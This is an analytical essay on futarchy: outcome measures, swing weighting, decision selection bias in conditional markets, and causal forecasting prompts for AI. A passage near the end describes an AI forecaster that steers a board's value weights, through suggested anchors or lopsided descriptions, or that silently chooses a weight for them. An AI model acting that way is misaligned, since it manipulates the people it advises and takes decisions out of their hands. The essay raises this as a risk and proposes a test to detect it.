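Futarchy needs a single index because it adopts a policy when one price is clearly higher than another. Nobody separately judges whether a policy that raises incomes but shortens lives is worth adopting. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson recommends one standard measure for almost all big decisions, and specialised measures only for decisions too small to affect that measure.

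He argues that consistent choices require a single scale of value. Suppose one government department gives up 3 units of benefit to remove 2 percentage points of risk, while another refuses to give up 1 unit to remove 2 points of the same risk. If both had decided the other way, the government would face the same total risk and have 2 more units of benefit.

This is a good reason to value a risk at the same rate everywhere, but it doesn't mean anyone has to fix the rate before seeing the options. A group whose members have different rates also has no single rate. If a person or a board makes the final choice, an adviser can report each outcome separately and let them combine the outcomes. Markets need more traders for every extra outcome, but an AI forecaster can add one with some extra computing.

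### Hanson's measure of national welfare

The simplest version of GDP+ that Hanson offers is a discounted average of the square root of GDP in each future year. If r is the yearly discount rate and d = 1/(1 + r), we can write it as

W = (1 − d) × (√GDP₀ + d√GDP₁ + d²√GDP₂ + …)

Taking the square root penalizes risk. A guaranteed GDP of 100 scores 10. A coin flip between 64 and 144 also scores 10, the average of 8 and 12, even though its average GDP is higher, at 104. Hanson's second version adds up the square roots for separate groups, divided by region, ethnicity, age or income, which penalizes inequality. A country with two groups at 100 each scores 20, and so does a country with one group at 64 and another at 144, although the second country is richer by 8. Representatives could also give some groups more weight than others, which Hanson says could amount to affirmative action or discrimination.

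More elaborate measures could also count culture and happiness, and could give violations of basic rights a large negative weight. Hanson also suggests, as one possibility, weighting any person anywhere at 10%, and allies, possible children and likely migrants at 50%. These weights can determine whether a policy passes. Suppose a policy gains 10 units for each of a million citizens and loses 4 units for each of 20 million foreigners. It passes if the foreigners are weighted at 10% but fails at any weight above 12.5%, so it would fail if they were allies, weighted at 50%.

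The discount rate matters just as much. In *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*, Hanson reports 25 polls that he ran on the social network X about what a futarchy should aim for. The median discount rate chosen was 2.1%, though few people answered. At that rate, a benefit a century away counts for about an eighth as much as the same benefit today. At 5%, it would count for less than a hundredth. Hanson observes that 2.1% is close to the recent growth rate of the US economy. If the measure also used square roots, it would already give less weight to extra income in a richer country, so anyone who chose 2.1% because people will be richer in future would be counting growth twice.

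Another way to protect the distant future is to include a distant goal in the outcome measure. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson proposes putting perhaps 30% of the weight on a goal that a collapsed civilisation couldn't achieve, such as a million people living in space, and the rest on ordinary outcomes like peace, income and leisure. His poll respondents ranked the space goal 18th out of 32 outcomes, and he concluded that people's values would have to change a lot before they chose such a measure.

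Bets on a sum over all future years would also never resolve. Hanson suggests defining total welfare as a weighted average of this year's figure and next year's total, as officials will define it next year. At a discount rate of 2.1%, this year's figure would get about 2% of the weight and next year's total 98%. Bets could then pay out quickly, but traders would have to forecast what future voters will want as well as what policies will do.

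Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, so Hanson would have officials estimate in retrospect how much risk of destruction the country had run, and include that estimate in the outcome measure. The estimate would itself be an unresolved forecast.

### Amending the measure

In Hanson's design, elected representatives define welfare, and independent agencies measure it. Several agencies could collect similar data, and the median would be the official figure. The agencies would keep publishing figures under old definitions while bets on those figures remained open.

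A rule bars markets from approving policies that substantially change how welfare is measured. Without it, markets would approve policies that only inflate the reported figure, because traders earn as much from those as from policies that make people better off. If two countries agreed by treaty to include each other's welfare in their own measures, representatives would vote on that part of the treaty and the rest would go to the markets.

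Representatives would build the definition case by case, perhaps starting with GDP. Supporters of an amendment would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new definition gets right and the old one gets wrong. Opponents would look for choices that the old one gets right and the new one gets wrong, and the representatives would decide which mistakes they could live with. Hanson credits Peter McCluskey with a variation in which representatives assemble a pool of hypothetical choices, and a jury or the legislature later decides a random few of them. Traders bet on which proposed formula will best match those decisions, so people judge only particular cases and the formula is a forecast of their judgments.

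Some mistakes will remain after all this. Suppose the measure leaves out unpaid childcare, and someone proposes a subsidy for parents who pay each other to look after each other's children. GDP would rise without any child getting more care. Hanson's remedy is a second market, which estimates welfare as representatives will define it in a year's time. A trader who spots the mistake can bet that representatives will correct it by then and that the subsidy will look harmful under the corrected definition. If prices in this market clearly indicate harm, the subsidy is vetoed. Hanson accepts that this rewards representatives who privately know how the definition will change.

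### Share prices and careers

A company can avoid most of this work by using its share price. Hanson calls this "profit-futarchy" in *Power Futarchy*. Markets estimate the firm's total market value under each major choice, and the firm picks the choice with the highest estimate. The share price is available every day and reflects the profits that investors expect decades from now. But it counts only effects on shareholders, so an injury to a customer lowers it only as far as the injury costs the company money.

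A city might also use a price as its outcome measure. In one of Hanson's polls, a majority preferred to judge a city-state by the total market value of its citizenships, if people could trade them, rather than by GDP, property values or the value of shares in the city's government. The price of citizenship would reflect anything that makes people want to live in the city, including things nobody thought to put in a formula. It would also give rich people's wishes more weight than poor people's.

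Simple financial measures can also favour decisions that hurt existing owners. (Optimism, a blockchain network, used one such measure, the funds deposited in projects, when it tried conditional markets.) In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson imagines an organisation that has $100 of investment and wants to maximise the capital invested over twenty years. Someone offers another $1 for 60% ownership. Total investment would rise to $101, so the markets may well approve the deal, even though the existing owners' stake would fall from $100 to about $40. Hanson calls this the hardest problem he knows of in the design. He suggests letting early decisions prohibit certain kinds of redistribution later, but he isn't sure which structure would work best.

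Chief executives may also resist profit-futarchy, because they often prefer to keep control over big decisions even when giving it up would be more profitable. Hanson doubts that investors can overrule them. His alternative is "power-futarchy", in which the outcome measure is one manager's success over the rest of their career. The manager would use market forecasts to judge which choices help that career. To discourage sabotage, everyone who could badly damage the career would receive a stake in it. They could sell the stake but couldn't bet against the manager.

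Hanson thinks this might also help firms on average, compared with having no markets. That is far from certain, but the proposal shows how little the forecasting method constrains the goal. The same traders, or the same AI, could forecast a merger's effects on both profits for the shareholders and the chief executive's career prospects. Both forecasts could be accurate and still support opposite decisions about the merger.

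### Swing weighting

If the measure contains several outcomes, somebody has to weight them. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) assigns this job to "decision stakeholders", whose preferences go into the calculation. Subject matter experts should judge how well each option performs without expressing preferences.

In swing weighting, stakeholders judge how much the actual difference between the best and worst options on each outcome matters. Asking them how important each outcome is doesn't work well, because most people would call safety very important, and that answer doesn't show how much benefit to give up for a given gain in safety.

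Suppose the lab from the first section adds a third option, a limited release to vetted customers, which would bring 9 units of benefit with a 2% risk of an incident. Releasing to everyone still brings 10 units at 4%, and delaying brings 7 units at 1%. On each outcome, the worst option scores 0, the best scores 100, and the third gets a proportional score in between. The board then compares raising the benefit from 7 units to 10 with lowering the risk from 4% to 1%. It decides that lowering the risk matters more and gives it a weight of 100, then gives raising the benefit a weight of 80 because it thinks that matters 80% as much.

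| Option | Benefit score (weight 80) | Safety score (weight 100) | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 100 | 0 | 44 |
| Limited release | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Delay three months | 0 | 100 | 56 |

These answers also determine the board's w, the number of benefit units that one incident cancels out. If 3 units of benefit have a weight of 80 and 3 percentage points of risk have a weight of 100, then those 3 percentage points are worth 3 × 100/80 = 3.75 units of benefit. So w is 3.75/0.03 = 125.

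The common mistake is to keep the same weights after the options change. Suppose new safeguards cut the risk to 1.5% for releasing now and 1.2% for the limited release, while delay stays at 1%. The risk swing is now half a percentage point, a sixth of what it was, so its weight should fall from 100 to about 17. A board that leaves it at 100, because safety is as important as ever, is treating an incident as a loss of 750 units. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, UK government guidance updated in 2024, gives a similar example of choosing a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyer, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing between them.

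Swing weights therefore depend on the forecasts, and w doesn't. A builder who wants to reuse people's answers should convert them to w first.

The same guidance recommends testing how easily the ranking changes. In its worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. C's win also depends on its score of 80 on the first criterion, which an earlier table in the guidance gives as 40. With a score of 40, C would lose under both sets of weights, so a builder should test the forecasts as thoroughly as the weights.

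### Leaving the weights open

An adviser can also skip the weighting and report the range of w that favours each option. With only the two original options, release is better below the break-even weight of 100 and delay is better above it. If new evidence lowers the forecast for releasing now from 4% to 3%, the break-even weight rises to 150, because delaying now removes only 2 points of risk. A board member whose w is 120 should switch from delay to release, although her values haven't changed. If the board had recorded only that she preferred delay, nobody would know to ask her again.

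Adding the limited release gives three ranges:

| Forecast risk if the lab releases now | Release is best | Limited release is best | Delay is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | w below 50 | w from 50 to 200 | w above 200 |
| 3% | w below 100 | w from 100 to 200 | w above 200 |
| 2.5% | w below 200 | never | w above 200 |

At 4%, this may save the board an argument. The members who set w at 50 and at 200 disagreed about whether to release or delay, but neither prefers any other option to the limited release, so they don't need to agree on w or even reveal it.

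The width of the range over which an option wins depends on the scale, so it doesn't measure how good the option is. In the top row, release wins over a range of 50 units and the limited release over a range of 150. But if we describe the same preferences by the share of the total swing weight that goes to benefit, each of the three options wins over exactly a third of the scale. An adviser that recommends the option with the widest range is therefore letting its choice of scale determine the recommendation.

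Ranges also become hard to read when there are many outcomes, since each outcome adds a weight. With five or six outcomes, an adviser could ask for rough weights and then report the smallest change in them that would alter the choice.

### Objections to fixing values in advance

Any written measure leaves things out, especially those that are hard to count. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get less of everything the tests miss. Hanson replies that traders differ from teachers, who bear the risk of bad luck when their pay depends on a noisy measure and can shift effort towards whatever it captures. Traders only make estimates, and he treats them as roughly indifferent to risk. So a government can include very noisy measures of things it cares about, such as the median verdict of several commissions that rank the beauty of city centres.

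This works for random noise, but not when a policy can push the error in one direction, as the childcare subsidy does. Hanson concedes that his system would increase such errors along with real welfare. He adds that every system of government has a measure that people try to game, which in a democracy is votes. That is true, but voters can change their minds about a politician as soon as they notice a trick, while a formula stays wrong until somebody amends it. This makes the one-year veto one of the more important parts of the design.

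A second difficulty is that people can use the same label to mean different things. Protecting freedoms came first in Hanson's polls, but one respondent may have been thinking of free speech and another of low taxes. The Government Analysis Function warns of this risk when a criterion has no defined levels. Averaging the answers makes the problem worse. If one board member takes "serious incident" to mean fraud and sets w at 50, and another takes it to mean deaths and sets w at 200, the average of 125 is right for neither event. Defined levels of severity would help, and so would Hanson's hypothetical choices, because people who mean different things by a word will usually choose differently in some cases.

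Many people also don't know what tradeoffs they would make until they see the options. A board may say that w is 300 and then balk at giving up 3 units of benefit to avoid a risk that now looks small. The UK procedure allows for this by having the group check the ranking against its expectations before accepting it. Refusing to revise the weights may leave the group stuck with a careless answer, but it will never learn anything from them if it changes them whenever it dislikes the result. A reasonable compromise is to let people revise a weight if they also apply the new one to a second decision in which they don't already have a favourite.

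The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz would avoid defining the measure in advance. Under his alternative, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, decisions follow the market's forecast of whether people will later approve of them. This lets people judge real results, but it makes their later approval the measure. People can get used to a bad policy, and those it harmed most may not be around to vote.

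The last objection is that whoever writes the measure has the power to write a policy into it. Hanson's example is a term that takes a large positive value if the government builds a certain road, so that traders have to agree that the road raises welfare. He would let courts strike out such terms, and says that at worst the system would work like an ordinary democracy. Other cases are less obvious. By Hanson's count, seven of the 32 outcomes in his polls could plausibly be strategies for achieving other outcomes on the list. The Government Analysis Function's test is that an objective should state what people need, not how to get it. "Maximise number of trainers" fails this test because there are other ways to increase training capacity, so the objective should be "maximise training capacity".

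Hanson also argues that the rich would have no more influence over the vote on values than they have now. But the vote would matter more, since a small change in one weight could affect every later policy, and lobbyists would know where to focus their efforts. The advantage over the current system is that the weights would be public, so opponents could at least see what they were arguing against. *Futarchy Futurism* predicts that public argument would shift from facts to which outcomes people want.

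### What an AI can do with the weights

An AI can do much of the drafting of an outcome measure, which is slow work for a legislature or a board to do case by case. A language model can write hundreds of hypothetical choices and show people only those where two draft measures rank the options differently. It can also search for easy ways to raise the score on a draft measure without achieving what people wanted, and describe them before anyone adopts the measure.

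The AI can also expose conflicts between people's answers. Suppose the board's swing weights imply that w is 125, but last year the same board gave up 2 units of benefit to lower a similar risk by half a percentage point, which makes sense only if w is at least 400. The AI can show the board both numbers and ask what was different. If it picks one itself, or uses the average without telling the board, it has chosen the weight for them.

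An AI that helps people work out their weights can also influence them. With the 4% forecast, the limited release is best when w is 190 and delay is best when w is 210. The AI could lead a board to choose delay over the limited release by suggesting 210 as a typical figure, or by describing an incident in detail and the benefits only briefly. Its Brier score would stay the same, because the score doesn't depend on w. This influence can be unintended, since a model with its own tendencies in weighing values, which some benchmarks try to measure, may choose examples that reflect them.

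A builder can test for this before release by randomly splitting users into two groups. The AI suggests a starting w of 50 to one group and 200 to the other, and everyone can change it. If the groups' final averages clearly differ, the starting value influenced users' answers, and the AI should ask for a number before it suggests one. The builder can run the same comparison with two descriptions of an incident, or with a plain questionnaire in place of the AI.

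## Asking what would happen under each option

Once people have agreed on what to measure, a forecaster has to predict it for each option. A decision-maker who asks "What is the chance of Y if they choose A?" wants a causal forecast, but the question can also be read as a request for a decision-conditional one. The two forecasts can differ enough to reverse the advice.

### What a nomination reveals

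In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of Democrats who want to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be more likely to win the presidency as their nominee. An AI forecaster might reason that socialists do better in economic crises, so if the party nominated Ocasio-Cortez, there was probably a crisis, and voters would probably blame the Republican president for it. The forecaster might therefore give her a 90% chance of winning and Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would be the stronger candidate both in a crisis and without one.

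In an invented example of how this can happen, 20 of 100 possible futures contain a crisis that the nomination did nothing to cause.

| | Crisis (20 futures) | No crisis (80 futures) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party nominates Ocasio-Cortez | 16 | 4 |
| Party nominates Newsom | 4 | 76 |
| Ocasio-Cortez's chance as nominee | 90% | 40% |
| Newsom's chance as nominee | 95% | 50% |

Newsom is more likely to win in both columns. But 16 of the 20 futures in which the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez contain a crisis, so a forecaster who learns only that she is the nominee gives her a (16 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4)/20 = 80% chance of winning. The same calculation gives Newsom 52%. If the party picked its nominee without regard to the economy, the chance of a crisis would be 20% whoever it picked. Ocasio-Cortez would then win 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the time, and Newsom 59%.

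If c stands for the state of the economy, the two forecasts for a nominee A are

P(win | A) = Σ P(win | A, c) × P(c | A)

P(win | do(A)) = Σ P(win | A, c) × P(c)

The decision-conditional and causal forecasts use the same chances of winning in each state of the economy. They differ only in the probability of each state, because only the decision-conditional forecast updates on the nomination. Hanson calls the resulting distortion decision selection bias.

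Conditional markets have this bias because the bets stand no matter why the party makes its choice. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares reading their prices as causal forecasts to confusing correlation with causation. A market would rate the blog's readers as more charming and good-looking than other people, even though reading it doesn't improve anyone's looks.

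Conditional market prices can differ from causal forecasts even when traders have no secret information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post on the LessWrong forum by Anders_H, gives an example with seven equally likely states of the world before an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. In two of them, North Korea drops a nuclear bomb on the United States no matter who wins, so the causal forecast is 2/7 for both candidates. But Clinton wins in three of the states and Bush in four, and each group includes one attack. The conditional prices would therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, even if every trader knew that the election made no difference to the risk.

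Kim Jong-un's survival in power affects both who wins the election and whether he attacks. If traders already knew whether he had stayed in power when they placed their bets, the gap in risk between the candidates would disappear. The risk of an attack would be 1/2 under either candidate if he had survived, and zero if rebels had overthrown him.

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether to choose the act with the best effects (causal decision theory) or the act that would be the best news (evidential decision theory). A reader's comment on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* points out that the two theories agree about everyday decisions, but conditional prices can mislead people even about those. For example, a party choosing its nominee can see whether there is a crisis, so its own choice tells it nothing new about the economy. A trader who bets a year earlier can't see that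 yet, so for the trader the party's choice can be evidence about the economy. The common criticism that futarchy follows the evidential theory therefore understates the problem.

### Why traders overpay for an uncertain option

In June 2025, Dynomight used a thought experiment about coins to challenge the hope that futarchy removes the bias. The reasoning behind that hope is that futarchy bases decisions on market prices, so an economic crisis could influence the choice only through those prices. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the play-money betting site Manifold, describes the challenge.

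In a simple version, a trader thinks a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents to her. Now suppose that after she buys, a laboratory will scan the coin and calculate its true chance of heads, and the seller will cancel the bet and refund her unless that chance is above 50%. The contract is now worth 60 cents to her, because the bet stands only if the coin has a 60% chance of heads. She would bid 55 cents for it, though she still believes the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads.

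In a decision market, other traders take the place of the scanner. If they know more about the coin than she does, they are more likely to bid its price above the cut-off when the coin is good, and she is more likely to get a refund when it is bad.

The two-coin version, which Hanson quotes and answers in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, shows that the bias can put options in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a conditional market, and when the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Someone who wanted heads and had to choose now should flip A.

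To see what a trader would pay for B, suppose the organiser will certainly flip it if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, other traders may find out and push its price down, in which case the organiser flips A and refunds the bets on B. Call the chance of that refund c. At a price of x, the trader's expected gain is

0.59 × (1 − x) − 0.41 × (1 − c) × x

Setting this to zero gives a break-even price of

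x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

| Chance of a refund if B always lands tails (c) | Break-even price of B |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $0.59 |
| 10% | $0.62 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 84% | $0.90 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

Coin A is worth 60 cents whatever happens, so B costs more than A once c passes about 4%. This can happen even when traders are rational and well informed, as long as they think somebody may learn the truth about B after they buy.

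The argument only works if at least one trader has examined B. If every trader bids 65 cents for B believing that the others have examined it, nobody has, and they will all pay 65 cents for a 59% chance of a dollar. Similarly, a trader who accidentally pushes a bad coin's price above the cut-off five minutes before closing should sell rather than take the high price as evidence that the coin is good.

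### Bolton Bailey's market

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran the two-coin example as a real market in 2025. He promised in the rules to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B up to about 90%, far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Another user set up derivative markets for both coins to try to correct this, but the gap remained.

A price of $0.90 implies, by the formula above, that c was about 84%. With a guaranteed reveal, c should have been close to 100% and the price close to $1. Perhaps some traders doubted that others would react properly to the reveal, or had better uses for their play money. Hanson's model assumes that the organiser flips the wrong coin with the same probability α whether B is good or bad. The price of B is then 0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α), and $0.90 corresponds to an α of about 14%.

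The early price was misleading, but the market's rule for choosing was sound. After the reveal, traders knew exactly what B was worth, so the rule would select B if it always landed heads and A if it didn't. This gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 83.6% chance of heads, compared with 60% from flipping A immediately. The only mistake would be to flip B before the reveal because its price was $0.90 and A's was $0.60.

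Dynomight therefore proposed a harsher version, in which the decision can come at any time. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close at once and the organiser flips the more expensive coin. If it is 2, everyone learns the truth about B. Otherwise nothing happens. The decision and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so c is 50%, B trades at about 74 cents, and half the time the organiser will flip B without knowing what it is.

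With coin A at 60%, this mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. If A landed heads 70% of the time, B would still have the higher price, and flipping B blind would lower the chance of heads by 11 points.

Manifold's newsletter compares the experiment to gerrymandering, a real flaw in elections that doesn't discredit republics. It argues that the result depends on three artificial conditions: traders know the exact odds, a hidden fact about one option is revealed before the decision, and the market alone makes the decision. But only the timing of the information is essential. Traders with rough estimates of the odds would still value the chance of a refund, and they would get one just as easily if a committee read the news before deciding. Organisations often learn more about their options while they are deciding, so this condition isn't very artificial.

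### No payout rule fixes the bids

Dynomight has a proof that changing what the contracts pay can't restore honest bids. Suppose a trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at a price of y, and z records whether the coin would land heads. The payout can be any formula f(x, y, z), except that the organiser cancels the bet and returns x if y is below a cut-off t.

Suppose two traders both think there is a 50% chance that the market will close below t. They also agree about what will happen if it doesn't, including the likely closing prices and a 70% chance that the coin lands heads. They disagree only about the chance of heads if the market closed below t, which one trader puts at 10% and the other at 50%. Their overall estimates for heads are therefore 40% and 60%, and honest bids would reflect the difference.

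When the market closes below t, both traders get their money back. When it closes above t, they expect the same payouts. So whatever formula the designer picks, any given bid has the same expected profit for both traders, and no formula can lead one trader to bid 40 cents and the other 60.

The proof first assumed only that the two traders agreed about the average result when the bet stood. A reader noticed that this wasn't enough, because f can depend on more than an average. Dynomight then strengthened the assumption so that the traders agree about every combination of closing price and result.

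The proof also assumes that a trader predicts the closing price and can't influence it. It depends on the refund, so it doesn't apply if the organiser sometimes picks an option at random, whatever its price (a remedy with its own drawbacks). Most importantly, the theorem is about bids, and a market in which every price is too high can still rank the best option first.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson says he had already discussed decision selection bias in a talk in October 1999 and in two papers published in 2006. His lecture slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it first among the problems he would discuss. He agrees that both of Dynomight's cases produce badly biased prices and that taking those prices at face value would be a mistake, but he thinks a well-designed futarchy can avoid the problem.

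His argument is that the bias requires three things to happen in order. Traders set a price, then new information appears, and then somebody uses the information to decide. If nothing is left to learn between the price and the decision, the decision can't reveal anything that the price doesn't already reflect. He proposes several ways to break the sequence:

- The organisation lets people with inside information trade, or publishes the information itself, so that it affects the price before the decision.
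- It announces the decision just before making it. Traders then needn't worry that it will depend on something they can't yet know.
- If nobody knows when the right time to decide will be, it adds "wait" as an option. A new market just before each possible decision time then compares acting now with deciding later.

Suppose the organiser in Bailey's market chose, the day before the reveal, between flipping A now (60 cents), flipping B now (59 cents) and waiting (about 84 cents). Bets on B would stand only if the organiser flipped it before the reveal, so its price would no longer include the benefit of seeing the reveal first. A would correctly be priced above B, and waiting, the best option, would have the highest price.

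Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the organisation should measure prices over a short period announced in advance, and pay traders more for information just before it starts, so that news doesn't arrive in the middle. The post also gives an example about a CEO, simplified here with invented numbers. A company's shares will be worth $110 if the board fires the CEO. If he stays, they are equally likely to be worth $80 or $120, which averages $100, so on current information the board should fire him. But suppose the board will learn the true figure before it decides. It will keep him only if the figure is $120, so shares trade at $120 in the market that assumes he stays and $110 in the market that assumes he is fired. If the board acted on those prices today, it would wrongly keep him.

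Hanson says he designed his example as a worst case. He plots a range of others, with different relationships between the two share values, and concludes that the problem is rare. The plots show that the bias often leaves the ranking unchanged. But they don't show how often real boards face the bad cases, and boards usually know more than outside traders do.

The remedies work better for hidden facts than for hidden intentions. Suppose the chair of the board secretly hates the CEO and, after firing him, would wreck the company to reduce his fortune. Traders who suspect this will expect lower share prices after a firing, even if the next CEO would be better. Letting insiders trade won't help much, because the chair has strong reason to hide her plans. Letting market prices decide whether to fire the CEO would help more, since traders could then infer nothing about the chair from the firing.

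### When nobody can hand the decision to a market

Voters won't let a market pick the president, and they learn things after traders bet and before the election. Scott Alexander suggested a way to deal with this in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026. In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election. Without oil, GDP would grow by 5% under the Democrats and 2% under the Republicans, and each party would have an even chance of winning. With oil, GDP would grow by 10% under the Democrats and 7% under the Republicans, but satisfied voters would re-elect the Republicans 90% of the time. Growth would be 3 percentage points higher under the Democrats in both cases.

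Ordinary conditional markets understate this gap. A Republican win suggests that somebody found oil, so the prices imply growth of about 3.9% under the Republicans and 5.3% under the Democrats, a difference of only 1.4 points.

Alexander would add a second layer of markets, where people bet on what the conditional prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, and the prices will be either 10% for the Democrats and 7% for the Republicans, or 5% and 2%. The average forecast is 6.25% for the Democrats and 3.25% for the Republicans, which restores the correct gap of 3 points. He notes that the method fails if voters act on something traders still don't know on that day, such as an improvement in voters' own finances that hasn't yet appeared in the statistics.

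It also relies on accurate prices for options that are about to lose, and traders have little reason to make those prices accurate. A commenter on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* asks why anyone would bet a price down from 10% to 5% if they expect a refund anyway. With Alexander's method applied to the two coins, B's price should fall to zero if B turned out to always land tails, but nobody would gain by pushing it lower once it was well below A's. If the price got stuck at 30 cents, the second layer would price B at 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × $0.30 = $0.71, again above A.

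### Approval as a sign of good times

Hanson's remedies keep outside information from influencing the decision after traders have set the price. Some critics of futarchy reply that the traders' own beliefs can cause the same bias, even when the market decides everything. Suppose somebody proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull for Times Square that would do the country slightly more harm than good. Traders might assume that a market would approve such an extravagance only when the economy was strong, and so treat approval as good news about the economy.

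For example, let national welfare be 100 in good times and 90 in bad, with each equally likely, and let the statue reduce it by 1. If the market approves the statue in 60% of good futures and 40% of bad ones, the conditional prices should be

approve: 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 89 = 95

reject: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94

The market approves a statue that makes everyone worse off if traders expect approval in more than 55% of good futures and less than 45% of bad ones. It can reject a good policy for the same reason. Suppose a bailout would raise welfare by 1, but traders expect it to be approved in 40% of good futures and 60% of bad ones. The market would reject it, because traders would forecast welfare of 95 if it were approved and 96 if it were rejected. Critics add that such beliefs can sustain themselves, because the prices depend on what traders think approval means. They expect the effect to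 be strongest when each trader knows only a little about the economy, which is also when an organisation would most want to combine their knowledge.

This clever objection works only if traders learn something from approval that they couldn't learn from the final prices. If approval follows automatically from the prices during an announced hour, a trader watching those prices can predict the decision, and she learns nothing more about the economy from it. The 60% and 40% have to come from information that is still reaching the market as it closes. That could easily happen in a thinly traded market, but it is the sequence Hanson warned about, with the traders themselves supplying the late information.

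The belief can also keep the price of the losing option too low. Suppose everyone knows that times are good. "Approve" trades at 99, but "reject" trades at only 90 because traders believe that only a country in trouble would turn down the bull. Someone who realises that rejection would bring 100 can profit by buying "reject", but only if she pushes its price above 99 and changes the decision. If she runs out of money at 97, she just gets a refund. A trader can therefore correct the superstition, but she may need a lot of money to do it.

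### Which prices to trust

A more modest defence of futarchy is that it can choose the right option even if it misprices the rest. For example, a conditional market for choosing a cancer treatment might include amputation of the left leg, with a 1% chance that tomorrow's scans will show it to be the best treatment. A trader can safely pay more for amputation than it is worth today, because she will get her money back if the scans rule it out. But if its price came close to winning before the scans, she could no longer count on a refund and would sell, which would keep the overpriced option from being selected.

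This works only if she can tell whether the decision will come before the scans. With Dynomight's random deadline she can't, and coin B still has the highest price, 74 cents, even though everyone knows the organiser may flip it without seeing the scans. The modest defence therefore depends on the same condition as Hanson's reply.

Dynomight is right that a conditional price isn't generally a causal forecast, even when the market makes the decision. Good timing removes much of the bias, as Hanson argues, but how far to trust a price depends on what happens after traders set it. Nobody has shown that a futarchy with good timing would usually choose badly, or that its prices would be reliable for every option.

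| Price | Use as a causal forecast |
| --- | --- |
| The leading option, just before an automatic decision at an announced time | Reasonable if trading is heavy and no news is arriving |
| An option far behind the leader | Poor, because nobody gains much by correcting it |
| Any option, while useful news is still to come | Poor, and likely to favour options that people know least about |
| Any option, when the people deciding know more than traders | Poor, unless they trade or publish what they know |

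### Putting the question to an AI

A prediction market has to pay out on something people can observe, so it can't pay out on what an option would have caused. As Scott Alexander notes, an AI forecaster isn't trying to win money from the user by exploiting the wording, so the user can simply ask it what an option would cause. After he sent FutureSearch a draft of his essay, the company added explicitly causal conditional forecasts to its product.

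It is easy to ask an AI what would happen under each option, but no outcome will show whether it answered that question. In the nomination example, a forecaster who answers the causal question gives Ocasio-Cortez a 50% chance of winning, and one who answers the conditional question gives her 80%. If the party nominates her and she wins, that doesn't show which question either forecaster answered.

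Scoring can even reward the wrong forecast. In the futures where the party nominates her, the candidate wins 80% of the time. A forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16 in those futures, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. So developers who train an AI on resolved questions of this kind will teach it to use the choice as a clue to the outcome, and a good record on such questions is no evidence that it can ignore that clue when asked.

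A better approach is to ask for the parts of the causal forecast separately. The AI can state the chance of a crisis, then each candidate's chance with a crisis and without one. The user then combines these parts, using the same 20% chance of a crisis for both candidates. Some of the parts will resolve normally. For instance, if the party nominates Newsom and there is no crisis, the forecast that gave him a 50% chance without a crisis will get a score.

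Anders_H considered a similar adjustment for markets and thought it impractical, because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions would need 1,024 markets for each option. An AI can easily answer many questions, though, and usually only two or three conditions matter much. The method still can't correct for a condition that nobody thinks to list.

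The conditions must also be ones the option doesn't cause. If nominating Ocasio-Cortez would cause a stock market crash, the crash is part of the nomination's effect and should count against her. An AI that held the stock market constant would hide that part of the effect.

The following template asks for all this in words that a user can adapt:

> Take the world as it is on [date], including everything you don't know about it. A coin toss now selects [option], and [the organisation] carries it out, so the choice is not evidence about the organisation's private information, plans or prospects. The public hears the usual kind of announcement and doesn't know about the coin toss. Before answering, list the conditions that could affect both the choice and the outcome, give each a probability, and use the same probabilities for every option. What is the probability that, according to [source],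 [outcome] happens by [deadline]? Include people's reactions and everything else that follows from the option. Answer for each option.

The coin toss is secret because people would react to a public one. Investors who heard that a board had fired its CEO on a coin toss would sell their shares because of the toss alone. For the same reason, the template lets the public draw its own conclusions from the announcement. The forecaster must not take a bailout as a sign of trouble, but if investors do and panic, their panic is a real effect of the bailout.

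A user can look for signs that the AI has answered the conditional question anyway:

- **A backstory.** The explanation includes something like "the board would only do this if sales were collapsing". The AI is guessing why the option came about, which the coin toss should have made irrelevant.
- **A lead that disappears.** Ocasio-Cortez is ahead overall, but Newsom is ahead when the user asks about a crisis and again when the user asks about normal times. The AI must be giving a crisis different probabilities for the two candidates.
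- **An effect on the past.** The AI is asked about last quarter's sales, which the company hasn't yet published, and predicts lower sales if the board fires the CEO tomorrow. Tomorrow's firing can't have changed them.
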